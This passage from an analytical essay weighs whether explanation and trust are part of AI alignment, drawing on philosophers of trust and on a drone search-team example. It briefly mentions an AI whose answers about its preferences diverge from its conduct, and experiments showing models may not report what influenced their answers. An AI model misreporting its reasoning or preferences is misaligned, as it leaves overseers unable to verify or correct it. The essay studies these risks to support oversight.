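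| Good team results, but low perceived alignment | The AI explains its choices poorly, or users have noticed a real fault | Interview users |

The most serious of these is misconduct by an AI that gave the right answers about its preferences, because it casts doubt on every other test that relies on the AI's answers. It is easier to miss a case where searchers trust the AI highly but catch few of its errors, since satisfied searchers have no reason to complain. The commander will see this problem only by counting errors, and should count them again when the AI is updated or the team moves to a different kind of site.

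## Deciding whether explanation and trust are part of alignment or aids to it

None of the commander's four conditions requires the AI to explain itself. An AI could meet all of them while giving nothing but recommendations. Some researchers nevertheless put explanation at the centre of alignment, while others think a well-tested system can do without it. They disagree partly because they run three claims together:

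- Explanation is *part of* alignment. An AI that people can't understand isn't aligned with them, however well it behaves.
- Explanation is needed *to reach* alignment. Without it, people can't give the AI the right goals or correct the wrong ones.
- Explanation is needed *to know* that alignment has been reached.

Suppose a searcher and an AI happen to weigh health and time identically, and the AI never explains a recommendation. They are aligned if alignment means matching weights, though neither of them knows it, but they may not be if it means an ongoing process between people and AI, as McKinlay and colleagues define it. Whether explanation is part of alignment therefore depends largely on the definition. However, if an AI counts as better aligned simply because it explains itself, nobody can test whether explaining improves alignment.

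The other two claims can be tested against evidence. Explanation helped the scouts learn their commander's values, but scouts that gave no explanations still learned something about them, so explanation isn't always needed to reach alignment. A tester can also check an AI's preferences with a few well-chosen questions, so explanation isn't always needed to verify alignment. But such a test fails if the AI's answers don't match its conduct, and then the tester needs some evidence of what produces the behaviour.

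### The case for explanation as central

Sreedharan and Kambhampati object that most work on value alignment sidelines the human or makes unrealistic assumptions about how people interact with AI. Combined with Sanneman and Shah's work, their argument runs as follows:

1. People set and correct an AI's goals according to what they believe it can do and has learned.
2. Those beliefs are often wrong.
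3. An AI that pursues a goal based on wrong beliefs may do something the person never wanted.
4. Explanation corrects the beliefs.
5. So alignment needs explanation.

The first three premises are hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the fourth premise makes explanation only one of several remedies. As the two-switch theorem illustrates, an AI that knows its supervisor's false beliefs can act on the supervisor's real wishes without correcting those beliefs.

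A defender can reply that real AI systems seldom know what people believe, and that when an AI silently acts on a wrong guess, the person has no stated guess to correct. This is a good reply, but asking the person a question can expose a wrong guess as well as an explanation can. The argument holds when the AI's model of the person is unreliable, the AI would have to ask too many questions or ones that are too hard to answer, and the person can understand an explanation well enough to act on it. A new user of a household robot may well be in this position.

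Ning Fan argued in 2025 that AI must be explainable to be trustworthy. According to Robertson's *AI, Trust and Reliability* (2025), Fan thinks opaque AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust. If Fan is right, a team that depends on well-placed trust also depends on explainability. Explanation would still not be part of alignment, because an opaque AI could pursue exactly the right goals even if no one had good grounds to trust it.

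### The case for trust without explanation

Fan was responding to Baron (2025), whose *Trust, Explainability and AI* distinguishes several kinds of trust. In some, we expect the other party to act out of goodwill or moral commitment, so we need to understand why they act as they do. Baron accepts that explainability is plausibly necessary for this kind of trust but thinks it is a mistake to trust AI in this way. In Baron's view, the kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI don't require explainability.

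In a radio interview, ABC's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), Baron describes two of these milder kinds. One is an unquestioning attitude, in which people rely on something without constantly asking whether they should. The other is discretionary authority, in which people hand over decisions, as they might give a lawyer power of attorney, and expect the system to work as its makers promised. Baron imagines finding an alien device that suggests recipes. If you keep liking the recipes, you can reasonably rely on the device even though nobody could explain it.

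The argument depends on what a device's good record can show. If you develop a nut allergy, years of good recipes are little evidence of whether the device will take it into account. Baron could reply that you should test the device again, and that you would also have to test any explanation it gave. Robertson also finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

A track record is enough to justify trust if it covers cases like the ones ahead, the system stays the same, and the system's mistakes show up in the results. The search AI's threat estimates can meet these conditions. The weight it gives to health may not, because that weight is hard to infer from how each site turns out. Baron's argument is therefore more convincing for trust in an AI's competence than for trust in its priorities.

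In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi define trust differently, as reliance with little or no monitoring. They say explainability fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that the AI is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor it less. They argue that explainability doesn't do this for the AI's users but may do it for the public, who have to trust the user and the AI together. For example, a patient who trusts the AI relies on the radiologist not to trust it completely, and so has more reason to trust a radiologist who can question the AI than one who always accepts its answer.

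### Replies to the arguments from reliability

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, examines four earlier arguments against requiring explanations and finds a weakness in each.

Robbins argues that explanations are useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable, and that such a person could write those considerations into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. Buijsman replies that people can recognize a good driver without being able to write down the rules of good driving. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add that a law school might agree to consider only grades and test scores without knowing how best to combine them. The searcher similarly knows that health and time both matter but not how much weight to give each.

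London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and concludes that we should judge AI by its results too. But a drug doesn't make decisions. A doctor who can't explain how aspirin works can still explain why they prescribed it, and an AI that recommends treatments is doing part of the doctor's job.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a reliable process is enough to justify belief in an AI's results. They add that any tool for explaining an AI would itself need explaining, and so on without end. Buijsman answers that some tools accurately describe a limited part of an AI's behaviour. For example, one kind identifies the smallest change to a loan application that would reverse the AI's decision, though this doesn't make the AI transparent.

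Krishnan proposes substitutes for explanation. Developers can look for discrimination in the pattern of outcomes, and people who disagree with an AI can find out which features it used. Buijsman largely accepts the point about discrimination. But knowing which features the AI used doesn't settle a disagreement if the person considered the same features and reached a different conclusion. When two people disagree in this way, they ask each other for reasons.

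These replies leave room for a requirement to explain without establishing one, as Buijsman acknowledged at the time. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) later argues for such a requirement, beginning with the observation that an accurate AI doesn't guarantee accurate decisions. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time when they worked alone and 53.9 per cent of the time with an AI that was 86 per cent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85 per cent accurate AI put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one.

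These results support the case for explanation less strongly. They show that people use accurate AI badly, but Buijsman concedes that common explanation methods have done little to help. The defence is that these methods failed to explain the AI, since people in the studies didn't understand it any better afterwards. That may be true, but it makes the position hard to test, because a defender can always say that an unhelpful explanation wasn't a real one. A study of reasoning puzzles supports explanation more directly. People who saw only a chatbot's answers kept relying on them after the chatbot got worse, and explanations seemed to reduce this risk.

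Buijsman also argues that people need reasons to contest a decision. Someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning has to know what the reasoning was. Other philosophers connect this need to autonomy, because people can't plan their lives around decisions they don't understand.

Even so, Buijsman would allow opaque AI in high-risk work if people can explain the final decision without referring to the AI. One such system helps doctors diagnose sepsis by suggesting hypotheses and further tests, and the doctors base the diagnosis on the test results. A health insurer can let an AI approve straightforward claims and have employees decide the rest without seeing its assessment. In the search task, the AI could tell the drone which doorway to film next and leave the decision to the searcher. The AI would still influence which evidence the searcher sees, so someone would need to check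 what it tends to leave out. This design is hard to apply to a coding agent, whose output is the decision itself.

### Dogs and their handlers

Wood compares opaque AI systems to military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind and knows that it may disobey, but trusts it after training and working with it for a long time. People can likewise train AI systems to do complex tasks but can't fully predict what they will do. Wood concludes that people should act as handlers of these systems and base their trust on familiarity.

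Familiarity can be more useful than technical knowledge. A pet owner may trust a dog more than an animal psychologist would, despite knowing much less about why dogs behave as they do. Training matters as much as ability. If you tell a hunting retriever and a guide dog to fetch something, both will do it, but the retriever will charge ahead while the guide dog takes care to keep its owner safe. In the terms of the search task, the handlers know that the two dogs weigh speed and safety differently.

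Wood lists several ways AI differs from dogs. A dog may make a mistake out of fear or frenzy, while an AI may fail because of a programming error, enemy jamming or tampered training data. A handler can learn to recognize a frightened dog but may get no warning that training data has been tampered with. Networked systems can also share a fault. If 100 dogs each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, one will fail on average, and all 100 will practically never fail together. If 100 drones run the same AI and have the same 1 per cent chance of meeting a signal that confuses it, the average is still one failure, but all 100 may fail at once.

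Another risk is that people become attached to the machines. A soldier once ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot, although such robots are meant to keep soldiers out of danger. Wood suggests letting people get used to a particular AI program and loading it into a vehicle only before a mission, so that they can sacrifice the vehicle without losing the AI.

A dog is much the same animal from one week to the next, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight. The new version may behave the same way in familiar cases but differently in unusual ones, so a handler may not notice that their instincts are out of date. Familiarity is a good basis for trust only if the system changes slowly or the handler has time to get to know each new version.

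Handlers also need a lot of information about the AI. Wood wants them to know how developers trained it, what data they used and what mistakes it made. Wood also wants handlers to try to break the AI themselves and to take part in repairs. This requires transparency about the AI's training and failures, but not about how it calculates each answer. A company that buys a finished model from a developer who keeps its training data secret can't give its staff this preparation. A short course can't replace it either. In a 2023 experiment that Buijsman cites, business consultants used GPT-4 on problems for which it lacked some of the context. Their performance fell by 16 per cent without training and by 29 per cent after a brief training session.

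### Trusting people

Wood makes a similar argument about people, who trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, points out that even research done entirely by people can reach wrong conclusions, because inferences from limited evidence are always risky. Demanding full transparency from AI would hold it to a standard that human experts don't meet.

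But people can usually answer for what they do. A searcher who doubts a colleague's advice can ask for the reasoning, point out something the colleague missed, and complain to the commander if the answer is bad. The searcher can also guess fairly well how a colleague feels about walking into a dark cellar, because the two have similar bodies and fears, an assumption nobody can make about an AI.

We don't demand reasons for everything. In Buijsman's account of Robbins's view, people don't have to explain a craving for Chinese food, but they do owe an explanation if they hit someone. The comparison with people therefore shows that trust doesn't require transparency, but a teammate may still owe reasons when others could get hurt. Peters similarly rejects the demand for full transparency but argues that explainable AI can provide reasons that justify an AI's output to the public.

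### Justification in place of explanation

When we ask people for reasons, we may care less about what caused a decision than about whether it was right. Babic and colleagues base their position on this distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which make the action right. A faithful explanation gives motivating reasons, while a justification gives normative ones. They argue that people affected by an AI's decision are owed normative reasons, which others can supply without knowing how the AI works, so a reliable AI whose decisions people can justify deserves trust even if nobody understands it.

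Their argument rests partly on the failings of current methods. Babic and Cohen (2024) had already argued that the usual explanations often can't guide people's actions, reveal the real reasons for a decision or support moral and legal judgements. One popular method, LIME, explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to it near a single case. Babic and colleagues compare this to drawing a straight line that touches a curve at one point. If a bank's AI refuses Steve a loan, the simple model may describe how the AI treats applicants very similar to Steve, but Stacey's application will need another simple model, and neither will show how the AI works as a whole.

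They compare justification to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's written decision and doesn't usually ask what was going on in that judge's mind. Even if the trial judge used to be a prosecutor and tends to favour the police, the decision can stand as long as the stated reasons are sound.

This is a sensible way to review one case, but not to predict the next. Someone deciding whether to give the same judge another police case would want to know about the bias. A team that will work with an AI for months faces the same kind of decision at every site, so it needs to know what the AI will do as well as whether its last recommendation was right.

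A series of justified decisions can help people predict what an AI will do, but mostly because of the decisions rather than the justifications. Suppose the search AI recommends the armoured robot at a site with a 30 per cent chance of a threat and recommends going straight in at 20 per cent. If it consistently follows a reward function of the kind used throughout the search task, its health weight must be between about 0.77 and 0.83. The searcher can calculate this without reading the justifications. The AI's stated reasons would improve the prediction only if they described a rule it actually follows, and then they would also be a faithful explanation.

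In another example, they imagine a simple, transparent program that allocates donor organs fairly, except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who understood the program would trust it less, so understanding doesn't guarantee trust. But people would be right to trust it less, and transparency lets them discover the flaw. Someone who saw only a good medical justification for each allocation might never find out that the patient's car mattered.

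Defenders of justification can reply that auditors should look for patterns across many decisions. Babic and colleagues consider a hospital whose policy is to treat the sickest patients first. If it finds that Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment, it has to ask whether the Black patients were less sick or whether its test misses sickness in them. An audit like this could also reveal the red-car rule, but it requires many decisions, and some patients may suffer before the pattern emerges.

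Some philosophers would go further and have a second AI write the justifications, which would make it possible to justify thousands of decisions a day. Babic and colleagues are sceptical because they regard moral reasoning as a human task. Another reason for caution is that, in the experiments on errors, well-written explanations often made people more willing to accept wrong answers.

Justification can replace explanation if a competent person reviews each important decision, auditors check the overall pattern, and nobody needs to predict what the system will do in a new situation. A hospital's transplant committee may come close to meeting these conditions. A coding agent that works overnight doesn't, because nobody reviews each choice as the agent makes it, and the developer has to decide in advance how much freedom to give the agent.

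### Reliance in place of trust

All of these positions assume that trust in AI is worth having. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that we can rely on AI but can't trust it. According to Ferrario (2025), philosophers have come to agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they still disagree about how this applies to AI. If the extra factor is goodwill or a sense of obligation, and AI has neither, then trusting an AI is a mistake. In that case, designers should aim to make the system dependable, and people should place any trust in whoever built it.

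Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, replies that some prominent arguments against applying the word "trust" to non-agents are not decisive. Restricting the word also limits our ability to distrust such things. A searcher who says "I don't trust this scanner" gives a useful warning without accusing the scanner of bad faith. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, also defend an account on which an AI can be trustworthy.

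Much of this dispute is about words. If trust is a willingness to depend on a system, a searcher can trust an AI that has no feelings, and Ryan's advice amounts to making sure that people depend on AI only as much as they should. That is as hard as calibrating trust, because people can accept wrong advice even if they never use the word "trust".

Ryan's position does affect design, however. A designer who aims for trust may give the AI a warm voice, apologies and expressions of concern, which all suggest goodwill, but one who aims for dependability instead has no reason to add them. The position also keeps responsibility with people. In the ABC interview, Baron says that when an AI fails, any moral wrong lies with those who released it before it was safe.

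Reliance alone is an incomplete aim for long unattended work. By Ferrario and Loi's definition, a developer who lets an agent run unmonitored all night trusts it. Ryan could call this unmonitored reliance, but the developer would need the same evidence about the agent's priorities either way. To make dependability the only aim, a designer would have to specify and test everything that people depend on the AI to do. This is realistic for a threat scanner but much less so for an assistant that answers an academic's email.

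### What AI companies ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to be open about its confidence and reasoning. The reasoning Claude writes before an answer may be exploratory, but it should reflect what really drives Claude's behaviour. Anthropic also wants Claude to be an AI that people can rightly trust on the evidence they have. Anthropic is therefore asking for both faithful explanation and calibrated trust, which comes closest to the claim that explanation is needed to know whether an AI is aligned.

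Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead users and should express uncertainty when it matters. But the Spec treats a model's chain of thought as hidden from users, except perhaps in summary. Users therefore have to judge the model mainly by its answers, which is closer to Baron's position.

These documents set out what the companies want. The experiments with planted hints showed that a model may not report what influenced its answer, so a user can't treat a company's request for honest reasoning as proof that the model's stated reasoning is honest.

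### What a designer should do

Each position holds only under certain conditions, so a designer can start from the conditions the team will face. Several rows of the table may apply to the same team.

| Condition | What it implies for a designer | Position it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are cheap and easy to notice | Test the AI on realistic cases and publish its record; offer explanations to those who want them | Trust can rest on a record (Baron) |
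| Mistakes are severe or hard to notice | Let the AI gather evidence or suggest checks, and have a person make and explain the final decision | People must be able to explain the decision (Buijsman) |
| People's values may shift | Have the AI regularly state what it thinks they want, after they have recorded their own view; check whether the AI caused the change | Explanation is central (Sanneman and Shah) |
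| People misunderstand what the AI can do or has learned | Correct the belief or ask which outcomes they want; don't settle for justifying one decision | Explanation is central (Sreedharan and Kambhampati) |
| People can check the reasons for a decision | Show them the evidence, and audit the pattern of decisions | Justification may be enough (Babic and colleagues) |
| People can't check the reasons | Give the AI's record in similar cases, or send the decision to someone who can check; avoid persuasive text | Dependability matters more than winning trust (Ryan) |
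| The AI works unattended for long periods | Limit its permissions, have it record its assumptions and trade-offs for review, and assign someone who knows its training and past failures; repeat the preparation after each update | Trust depends on familiarity (Wood), with explanation to support review |
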